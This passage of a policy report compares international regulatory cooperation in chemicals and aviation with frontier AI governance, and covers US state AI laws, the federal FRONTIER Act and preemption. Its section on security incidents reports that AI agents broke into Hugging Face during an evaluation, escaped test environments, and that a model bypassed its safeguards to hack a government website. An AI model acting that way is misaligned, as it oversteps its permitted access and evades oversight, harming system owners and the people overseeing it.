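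Some disagreements about AI could last as long as the one over GM food, for similar reasons. The EU Code's societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation, are closer to the GM food case than the risk of biological weapons is, because regulators cannot decide how much persuasion to allow just by testing how persuasive a model is.

### Chemicals: shared data, separate decisions

The system for sharing chemical test data grew out of a scandal. *35 Years of GLP in Germany*, a history of laboratory standards, reports that American inspectors checking safety studies of medicines in the 1970s found that some laboratories had replaced dead animals without recording it, or altered data to match their final reports. The Food and Drug Administration responded with binding rules on *good laboratory practice* (GLP), which took effect in June 1979. Such rules require a laboratory to plan its studies,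 train its staff and keep records that an inspector can check.

The OECD had been working on chemical safety since 1971. It began with individual substances such as mercury, but by the middle of the decade thousands of new products were entering the market and a case-by-case approach was too slow. The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* describes the system that its members built instead, called Mutual Acceptance of Data. It has four parts:

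- **Test guidelines** set out how to perform each test, for example how to measure whether a substance is toxic to fish.
- **Good laboratory practice** makes it possible to check that the laboratory did what it reported.
- **Inspections** by each government cover its own laboratories. Every ten years, inspectors from other countries evaluate each national inspection programme.
- **A binding duty**, adopted in 1981, requires every member to accept data from any other member if the laboratory met both standards.

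According to an OECD summary, the 1981 decision requires members to accept the data but only recommends that they use the guidelines in their own testing. The Government of Canada says a 1989 decision limited the duty to accept data to countries that had set up an authority to monitor their laboratories. Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997, and seven have done so fully, including Brazil and India.

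Suppose a German company tests a new pesticide at a German laboratory and then applies to sell it in the United States. American officials have to accept the German results as valid evidence and cannot make the company repeat the tests merely because they took place abroad. But they can ask for tests the company has not done, and they can conclude from the same evidence that the pesticide is too dangerous to sell.

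The savings are large because the tests are expensive. Testing one new pesticide ingredient costs about €21.5 million. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) put the net benefit of its chemical safety programme at about €309 million a year, and two-thirds of the gross savings came from pesticide tests that companies did not have to repeat. This is an estimate of what would happen without the system. Based on surveys of companies, the OECD assumed that a second country would otherwise reject 35 per cent of the data on new pesticides and 30 per cent of the data on industrial chemicals. At 35 per cent, the expected cost of repeating pesticide tests is:

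€21.5 million × 0.35 ≈ €7.5 million for each ingredient and each additional country

The total would be much lower if the companies had overestimated how much data foreign regulators would refuse. It would be higher if the OECD had counted the sales that companies would have lost while they repeated the tests. Industry sources said those sales could be worth about as much as the total itself. An OECD estimate from 2010 was €177 million, but part of the increase since then comes from adding biocides, such as disinfectants, to the calculation. Without them the 2019 figure would be about €248 million, a rise of 40 per cent instead of 75.

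Governments have kept their freedom to decide which pesticides to allow. The EU withdrew the weedkiller atrazine in the mid-2000s because its levels in groundwater exceeded a limit that applies to all pesticides, however toxic they are. American farmers still use it. More toxicity tests would not have settled the disagreement, because the two sides had different rules on pesticides in water.

The duty to accept data also has limits. *Critical appraisal of the european commission roadmap towards phasing out animal testing* notes that regulators still decide whether a result is relevant to their question, even when the test followed an OECD guideline. Some members also prefer their own methods. *Key Opportunities to Replace, Reduce, and Refine Regulatory Fish Acute Toxicity Tests* gives the US Environmental Protection Agency as an example and says that such methods can differ markedly in design.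 A company that wants to sell everywhere may therefore run an additional test. The OECD expects agreement to slow as the science gets more complicated and more countries take part.

### Aircraft: relying on someone else's approval

An aviation authority that accepts a foreign approval gives up more control than a chemical regulator that accepts foreign data. The country where a company designs an aircraft has the main responsibility for certifying it. Other countries then *validate* the certificate, normally by checking selected parts of the work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 1982) explained in a circular that without agreements to do this, manufacturers would have to go through much the same testing for every country that bought their aircraft.

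The agreement between the EU and the United States took more than seven years. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signature of an Agreement* (2007) dates the Commission's request for permission to negotiate to November 2003, and the agreement took effect in May 2011. Each side agreed to accept the other's findings and approvals. Under a similar European agreement of 2009, such acceptance requires each party to have confidence in the "continued reliability" of the other's assessments, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 30 March 2009 on the signature of an Agreement* (2009).

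For some years, as that confidence grew, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took a smaller part in reviewing aircraft that the FAA had approved. Then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators linked both crashes to MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FAA, EASA to collaborate on new airplane certification* (2024) reports that Boeing had not disclosed key details of the system to the FAA. European regulators who relied on the FAA's review had therefore also relied on the incomplete information Boeing gave it.

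EASA grounded the MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. BloombergQuint's *Europe Says 737 Max Won't Fly Until Its Design Review Complete* describes this as a break with convention. AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019) reports that, before letting the aircraft fly again, EASA insisted on certifying Boeing's design changes itself and on reviewing safety-critical systems that the agreement had left to the FAA. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said that its engineers had "started from scratch", according to Aviation Today (2021). EASA ran its own flight and simulator tests and cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA published its final approval. Ky told the European Parliament that the trend towards less European involvement had ended.

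The agreement survived. In June 2024 the two agencies promised to "rely on one another" again where the risk was low enough, although EASA was still asking for changes to the flight controls of another Boeing aircraft, the 777X. The FAA had also tightened its rules to make manufacturers treat changes to key flight controls as major. On 20 October 2026 it certified the 737 MAX 10, which has an improved sensor for the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) calls it the first commercial aircraft to be certified fully under a reform Congress passed in 2020. EASA was already carrying out its own validation that summer, according to CAPA's *EASA making 'very good progress' on validating 737 MAX 10*.

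The crashes also show that duplicate work can be worth the money, a benefit the OECD's savings estimate leaves out. Suppose a regulator misses one dangerous flaw in ten. If a second regulator accepts the first one's approval, one flaw in ten still gets through. If the second reviews the aircraft independently and is equally good, both miss only one flaw in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). In practice, the two would use similar methods and documents, and if the second misses half of what the first missed, five flaws in a hundred get through. A second review is therefore most useful when the regulators work differently, and common test methods reduce that benefit.

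Governments can also use approvals in trade disputes. On 29 January 2026 President Trump accused Canada of wrongly refusing to certify several business jets made by the American company Gulfstream. He said the United States would decertify all Canadian-made aircraft and impose a tariff unless Canada changed its decision. The legal basis for decertification was doubtful, because the FAA's rules appear to let it revoke certificates only for safety reasons. Canada's transport minister said he did not interfere in certification. Less than four weeks after Trump's threat, Canada approved the remaining models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026). Canada may have approved them on technical merit alone, but outsiders can no longer be sure. Each such case makes it harder for other authorities to treat a foreign approval as a purely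 technical judgement.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Each of the three arrangements took years to set up and depended on conditions that frontier AI only partly meets.

| Arrangement | Time to set up | What it depended on | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies follow EU data protection rules abroad | 6 years from the GDPR's proposal to its start | A large market, regular fines, and practices that are expensive to vary by country | The market is large enough, but fines are still to come and many practices at release are cheap to vary |
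| Regulators accept foreign chemical data | 10 years from the OECD's first work to the binding duty | Stable test methods, inspected laboratories and a legal duty | Institutes have begun to agree on methods, but have no common inspections and no duty |
| Regulators rely on foreign aircraft approvals | More than 7 years for the EU and the US | A trusted lead authority and full disclosure by the manufacturer | No authority in the three jurisdictions approves models before release |

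Frontier AI has two advantages over the earlier cases. It has few developers, so a regulator can deal with all of them directly, whereas chemical regulators needed a system that worked for thousands of products and many laboratories. The leading models are also global products, so institutes in London and Washington can test the same model without the differences in climate, diet or farming that complicated the debate over GM crops.

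Stable tests are much harder to achieve. A chemical's structure doesn't change, so a ten-year-old toxicity study can still be useful. But a developer can change an AI model's behaviour by training it further, adding a safeguard or giving it a better tool, and earlier results may then no longer apply. Methods for testing AI also go out of date. Before the OECD adopts a test guideline, several laboratories usually try the method on the same substances to see whether they get the same results. *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* argues that these trials are fundamental to regulators' trust in foreign data. If AI institutes ran similar trials for a set of hacking tasks, new models might be able to solve every task before the trials were finished.

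AI's short product cycles make the problem worse. Boeing introduced the MAX 10 in 2017 and waited almost ten years for American approval, as KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports, which left time for several authorities to examine the aircraft in turn. By contrast, AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in late July 2026, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. A review as long as EASA's investigation of the MAX, which took over 20 months, would outlast several generations of models. Regulators could instead examine the developer's testing process and security, which change more slowly than its models. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 move towards this approach.

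Frontier AI also lacks trusted inspectors. AISI and CAISI know each other's work well, but no outside team evaluates either institute, and neither government has promised to accept the other's results. Accepting them could lead to the kind of failure seen in the MAX case. If AISI relied on an American test and the developer had hidden a relevant ability from the testers, Britain would not know about it either. Trust also depends on politics. In September the White House asked developers to withhold models from British testers until American authorities had finished, which would make any ally cautious about depending on American approval.

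Of the three arrangements, the one for chemicals is probably the easiest to adapt, because governments could share evidence without agreeing on how much risk to accept. The financial case would be weaker than it was for pesticides. Suppose that developers release 20 frontier models a year, that a full set of government tests costs $3 million, and that two further jurisdictions would each reject 35 per cent of the results. The expected cost of repeating tests would be:

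20 × $3 million × 2 × 0.35 = $42 million a year

That is a small sum for companies that can spend more than $100 million training a single model. Delays would matter more to them. If each repeated set of tests delayed a release by two weeks, a developer would have a strong reason to support a common system, and the OECD lists industry support among the reasons for its own success.

Governments could begin by agreeing on a few tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons, inspecting one another's institutes, and accepting results only for the exact version of the model tested and only for a few months. Each government could still act differently on the same result, as the EU and the United States did with atrazine. After the 1981 decision, the OECD's members took eight years to make inspections a condition of accepting data, and the substances they were testing, unlike AI models, did not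 change in the meantime.

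## Whether US state laws will become a national standard

Governments could agree to accept one another's chemical data because each had a national authority to carry out the agreement. The United States has no such authority for frontier AI. CAISI tests models only by agreement, and the binding duties come from California, New York and Illinois. The US Constitution lets states regulate businesses unless valid federal law displaces their rules, which is called preemption. The state laws could become a national standard if developers followed them everywhere or Congress adopted their contents.

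### How three states came to share a text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before Senator Wiener expanded SB 53 beyond whistleblower protections, so the first version of RAISE cannot have copied California's final law. The texts converged after California enacted SB 53 in September. Governor Hochul signed RAISE in December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The final text, which she signed in March 2026, had California's revenue test and no ban on releasing dangerous models, but kept New York's reporting deadline. This sequence supports the GW Regulatory Studies Center's view that the states coordinated their laws, but only from the RAISE amendments onward.

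California's legislature removed mandatory outside evaluation from SB 53 before the final vote, and New York's legislature dropped an outside audit requirement from an earlier version of RAISE. Illinois kept its annual audit requirement in SB 315, which became law on 6 July 2026. Developers already faced most of the bill's other duties in California, which may have made the audit easier to add.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced 17 days later, has a very similar audit clause. It repeats the Illinois rules on the auditor's independence, access to documents and review of internal controls, as well as the 30-day deadline for publishing a summary. The bill also provides for machine-readable summaries, as Illinois does, and has the same 72-hour deadline as Illinois and New York. These similarities suggest that the federal drafters worked from the state texts, although both could have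 used an earlier draft.

### Utah's failed bill

State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, tried to pass a similar law in Utah. His bill, HB 286, used California's thresholds and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Broadband Breakfast reports that it also would have given whistleblowers a right to sue and required child protection plans for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access.

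The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. But on 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable." The bill died in the Senate. According to Keith, Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back in the coming session, when he will be a senator himself. He beat a sitting Republican senator in the June primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent. Voters weigh many issues in a primary, but his support for AI regulation clearly did not stop most Republican voters from choosing him.

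Utah is evidence that state legislators can copy the text of a frontier law more easily than they can enact it. All three states that have enacted frontier laws had Democratic governors and legislatures, over which a Republican White House has less influence. Most AI bills fail even without White House opposition. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about 12 per cent, became law.

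### Federal attempts to displace state law

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried several times to limit state AI laws. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and an article on the privacy group EPIC, both from Broadband Breakfast, describe the main attempts.

| Date | Attempt | Legal effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | Would have overridden state law | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
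| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Directs federal agencies but cannot repeal state laws | A task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a threat to some broadband funding |
| March 2026 | A White House legislative framework | None unless Congress acts | No statute by early December 2026 |
| July 2026 | A proposed policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Gives the agency's view of existing law | The FTC asked for public comments |

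The executive order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money from a federal programme to expand internet access. This gives a governor a reason to oppose a law even if the president can't cancel it. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC has also denied that the FTC can preempt them. The FTC's proposed statement relied on implied preemption, under which a state law gives way where it conflicts with federal law, even if Congress did not say so.

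Federal pressure may have contributed to Colorado's decision to replace its 2024 AI Act in May 2026. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act, but no court had ruled by then. The new law relies mainly on notices, and EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. But the administration has not removed any of the three frontier laws.

### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

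On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI models. The draft would also have written CAISI into law, with $100 million a year for three years, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. CAISI would have licensed the outside organisations that audit large developers.

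Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft was split into separate bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws but sorts developers differently. A *large* developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a *very large* developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The spending test brings in well-funded companies before they have many customers. Developer B, the imaginary company with $300 million in annual revenue, avoids most duties under the state laws. If it had earned that much for three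 years and spent $1 billion on AI, the federal bill would require it to publish a framework and have an annual audit.

The bill does not mention CAISI. It gives most of the new powers to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license auditors and write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. CAISI could continue its voluntary testing, but it would be separate from the office enforcing the law unless the Commerce Department combined them. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, whereas EU officials can bring a smaller model under their rules.

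Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own framework. Very large developers would also need a licensed *independent verification organisation* to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. The organisation would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the organisation would then have seven days to say whether the plan was good enough.

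An adequate safeguard, under the bill, is one that leaves a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits but had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The expected loss would be:

0.01 × $200 billion = $2 billion

The model passes on this simple calculation, even though many people would object to a 1 per cent chance of such a disaster. The result also depends on uncertain estimates of benefits, which a developer has a strong incentive to inflate. The Under Secretary could require a stricter method when writing the rules for assessors.

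The FRONTIER Act would be stricter than state laws on incident reporting in one important respect, because it counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. In the earlier example, developer C discovered such a theft on 1 March 2027 and had nothing to report to any state. Under the Act, it would have to report the theft by 4 March. Developers B and C could both be fined up to $1 million for each day that a violation of the reporting or transparency rules continued.

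The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with possible renewal. Other federal officials, including the president, could not otherwise restrict a model on that ground. This limit might prevent another sudden ban like June's on Mythos and Fable, but a court would first have to decide whether an export order based on national security was really about catastrophic risk.

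Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would impose duties similar to those in the FRONTIER Act and override state rules in much the same areas. Under Anthropic's bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary order the halt first and the developer challenge it later.

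### What section 9(b) would displace

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, or incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws. The bill drops the June draft's three-year limit, so the restriction would be permanent. In December, Fiefia criticised a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI," an objection that applies more strongly to a permanent restriction.

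The bill does not define "new." A court could read the word as protecting duties that states had already enacted. But the clause also forbids enforcement, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 among the laws the clause was meant to reach. The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois would probably survive, because whistleblowing is not one of the three areas. California's laws on training data and watermarks, which Trahan's office listed among the June draft's targets, would probably survive too, because they are not about catastrophic risk.

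The federal duties would not cover everything that states would be barred from regulating. For incident reporting, section 9 restricts state rules on any "AI model", while the federal duty covers only frontier models. A state therefore couldn't require the developer of a smaller model to report a serious incident, even though federal law wouldn't require it either.

For a year after the bill became law, developers could also face weaker requirements than before. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the state rules could lose their force that day, because Section 9 has no delayed start. The Under Secretary would have until 28 August to set up the incident reporting system, and developers would have until March 2028 to publish their federal frameworks. According to Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked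 Congress not to preempt state laws until their replacements were ready.

### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that changed section 9(b) from a federal ceiling to a federal floor. The federal act would override only state laws that protect the public less than it does. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

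For example, suppose the federal act is in force and Illinois then amends its own law to require two audits a year and an outside test of each new model. Developer C releases two models a year. It counts as large under the federal act but has not spent enough to count as very large. Assume an audit costs $2 million and a test costs $3 million.

Under a ceiling, Illinois could not enforce its rule, and C would pay $2 million for the one federal audit. Under a floor, the Illinois rule would stand. One of its two audits could probably satisfy the federal duty as well, so C would pay:

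2 × $2 million + 2 × $3 million = $10 million

C sells the same two models in every state, so customers in Texas would also benefit from the tests. A floor would therefore let one large state set the practice for the whole country, as California once did with car emissions.

The comparison is harder if a state rule is stricter in one way and laxer in another.

| Illinois rule | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
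|---|---|---|
| Two audits a year, plus tests of new models | Illinois cannot enforce it | It stands |
| One audit every two years | Illinois cannot enforce it | The annual federal audit replaces it |
| One audit every two years, plus tests of new models | Illinois cannot enforce it | Depends on how a court compares the rules |

If a court judged each requirement separately, C would need the annual federal audit and the Illinois tests. If it compared the two laws as a whole, it might set aside the entire Illinois rule. Congress could avoid the dispute by specifying in the act how to compare the laws or by letting an official decide, though that official could favour the federal rule.

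### What the November elections may change

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so from January they will control the committees that decide which bills advance. This makes a federal ceiling less likely and lets Trahan pursue a floor with less Republican support. Democrats would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, the Senate procedure for delaying a vote, and President Trump could veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, at least 11 more senators than the Democrats have.

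H.R. 9925 will also expire with the current Congress, so its sponsors will have to introduce a bill again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists competing proposals to require shutdown mechanisms, have NIST lead the testing of models, and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the earlier Obernolte–Trahan draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

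Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will be a member of the new House. He wants federal transparency rules, independently verified safety standards, fines and whistleblower protection. Although he will be only one of 435 members, he will give California's approach an experienced advocate in Washington.

The elections may affect state law sooner than federal law. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, which could follow California, New York and Illinois without waiting for Congress. At a panel in December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Matt Schruers, the president of CCIA, expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

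### The case for one rule and the case for the states

Schruers says the main question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach," and that preemption is not an end in itself. He worries that states will define AI products differently and that the cost of following conflicting rules will hurt small companies most, some of which may withdraw from states with difficult laws. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who supported the June draft, argues that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make the United States fall behind China.

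CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so more than 90% of the saving depends on CCIA's assumption that state laws slow adoption considerably. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, whereas the three frontier laws apply to few companies and share most of their text. A developer can meet all three laws' ordinary reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The argument against a patchwork of state laws is therefore stronger for rules about hiring software or chatbots than for the rules on catastrophic risk that section 9(b) would displace.

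Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. Federal drafters, for example, now want something similar to the Illinois audit. In a June letter, 203 legislators from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to get state protections struck down in court. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, described state legislators as a backstop while Congress has stalled.

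Supporters of state authority disagree about how far it should extend. Fiefia wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Butler thinks Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them in a national law, and let ordinary conflict preemption settle direct contradictions. His proposal would give companies much of the uniformity that Schruers wants, but with the strictest state rules as the standard. Companies could accept that only if they care more about having a single set of rules than about having lighter ones.

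### Promises to the White House

The administration has also encouraged companies to regulate themselves, first through the White House accord of September. By mid-October, the White House and some of the leading companies had released a second document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path toward self-regulation but says it leaves governance questions unanswered. The accord gives companies specific tasks, while the Joint Commitment is aimed at a broader standard that the industry would apply to itself. Both are voluntary, so neither can displace a state law.

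The accord's promise of an outside auditor is the easiest to compare with the statutes.

| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Annual audit from 2028 | Annual audit, starting about a year after enactment |
| Maximum fine | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day |
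| Who can enforce it | Nobody in court | The state attorney general | The US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |

The accord takes effect sooner than either law, which is an advantage if the companies do what they promised. It might also gain some legal force in California, where a large developer that wrote the accord's audit into its published framework could face a penalty under SB 53 for skipping the audit.

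### Is American law moving toward the EU's?

In the July commentary for the GW Regulatory Studies Center, Joseph Dunne wrote that developers would probably follow the strictest common rule wherever their customers were, making the state laws a national standard in practice. His main evidence that American law was moving toward the EU AI Act was the June draft. Like the Act, he wrote, it defined a product and the companies responsible for it, required a safety check before the product reached the market, and required reports of serious incidents. Dunne considered the draft stricter than the Act because it required an independent assessment, whereas a European manufacturer could declare its own compliance.

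Dunne used the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The table below adds that law's chapter on general-purpose models, which matches the FRONTIER Act more closely.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most powerful general-purpose models | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a product under the law | Its intended use | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by officials | More than 10^26 operations |
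| Before release | A conformity check, often by the provider itself | No approval; signatories of the Code send a report | No approval; the developer publishes a report |
| Outside assessment | Required for some systems | Under the Code, with exceptions | Annual audit of large developers; further assessments of very large ones |
| Power to stop a model or system | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |

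The table weakens Dunne's argument about safety checks before release, because the FRONTIER Act schedules outside assessments by the calendar and a developer could release a model between two of them. The table also reverses part of his conclusion about strictness, since European officials can act against a wider range of risks and have powers over smaller models. But his broader claim is better supported when the comparison includes the chapter he set aside, because both laws would require developers to assess and mitigate severe risks, secure their models and report incidents to an authority that can restrict a model.

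The similarity is also weak evidence of European influence. The federal bill's threshold, definition of catastrophe and compliance audit all have American precedents, and its duties for developers would mostly extend what the states already require. The bill's power to suspend a model has no equivalent in the state laws. If Congress leaves that power out or passes nothing, American regulators will still lack one of the strongest powers the European Commission has had since August 2026.

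## How security incidents and economic rivalry move governments together or apart

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on frontier models about three weeks after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act had set that date two years earlier, so the timing was not a response to the break-in. To judge whether an incident led to a policy, one has to check whether the policy-makers cited it and whether they had begun work on the policy before the incident.

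### Four events and what followed

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

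News broke in September that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. The Straits Times reports that on 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. In late November, a cyberattack led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take services offline.

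| Event | Government | What it did next | Cited the event? | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Washington | Treasury and Federal Reserve warned bank chiefs, 7 April | Yes | No |
| | Washington | Executive order on voluntary testing, 2 June | Officials cited it | Partly: federal testing began in 2024 |
| | Brussels | Sought access for the EU's cybersecurity agency, by June | Yes | No |
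| | London | Bank of England group met, 22 April | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face breach (July) | Washington | Completed the testing framework, 3 August | None identified | Yes: the June order set a 60-day deadline |
| | Brussels | Enforcement powers began, 2 August | No | Yes: set in 2024 |
| | Brussels | Commission president invited developers to talks, mid-September | Indirectly | No |
| | London | Minister reported to Parliament, 7 September | Yes | No |
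| Australian breach (disclosed in September) | Washington | White House Accord, 29 September | Unclear | Unclear |
| | Brussels | None identified | | |
| | London | Said it would consider compulsory incident reports, 12 October | Minister cited industry warnings | Partly: the bill was already before Parliament |
| Autumn cyberattacks | Washington and Brussels | None identified | | |
| | London | Prime Minister's statement, 30 November | Yes | Partly: AI was already a G20 priority |

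Four responses clearly cited the event and began after it: the two meetings about banks, the EU's request for access and the British minister's report. None gave developers a new duty. Most of the measures with more lasting effects had begun earlier, so the incidents account for the governments' urgency more than for the rules.

The bank meetings come closest to being independent reactions to the same event. The Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of the largest American banks on 7 April, and the Bank of Canada met its country's lenders three days later. On 22 April the Bank of England's group concluded that British finance was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). But central banks are in regular contact, so even these meetings may not have been independent.

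The release of Mythos led to different policies on access because the governments started from different positions. American officials discussed the release with Anthropic beforehand. The UK's AISI tested the model before its release, and Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* describes AISI as the only body outside the United States known to have access at the start of June. The EU had to negotiate for access, and its officials flew to San Francisco, where one issue was how much access Anthropic would gain to European systems while the EU used the model.

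Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic told the Commission it needed US government permission to share the model. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was more than three months after the Commission welcomed progress in the talks, though the June export ban accounts for some of the delay. A shared shock can therefore push governments apart, as it did when Mythos gave Washington a reason to restrict access to a model that Brussels was trying to obtain.

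### From sector regulators to calls for a British AI act

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quoted the Financial Times as saying that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him at the time. Around the time of his party's autumn conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model.

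*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a technology lawyer, John Buyers, who said the minister was "overstating the position under English law." Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work in Britain without a licence, but this right does not amount to a ban on training, and it does not cover a model that a company trains in California and sells in London.

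By then, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, had already asked for a much broader law. Its report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published on 14 September, calls for a single AI regulator and for duties that increase with the risk of a system. The committee objected that existing laws mostly apply when someone uses AI, which leaves the responsibility with users rather than the companies that design it.

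The Joint Committee on Human Rights has made a proposal that resembles the EU AI Act. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists subliminal techniques and the inference of emotions among the uses the committee wants to ban, and the EU already restricts both. The committee would go further by prohibiting at least some development of very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence, and would leave the details to a public consultation. The Information Commissioner's Office, however, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

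The Joint Committee on Human Rights' report cites OpenAI's July 2026 breach as an example of AI systems overriding instructions, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. The breach did not prompt the committee's inquiry, which was already under way a year earlier. Its *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) shows members questioning witnesses on 2 July 2025.

### The call for a separate regulator

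The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a more specific proposal on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. These include the lack of any legal right to test models, any duty to report incidents and any power to stop a release. The report cites agents that had escaped test environments and accessed government systems. The committee had been taking evidence on AI since at least April, so the summer's incidents strengthened an existing inquiry.

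The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law, ministers would decide how much risk was acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training or testing, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend a service.

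Developers may be more willing to show AISI an unfinished model if its testers cannot fine them. But a regulator separate from AISI would depend on AISI's expertise unless it hired its own specialists from the same small pool.

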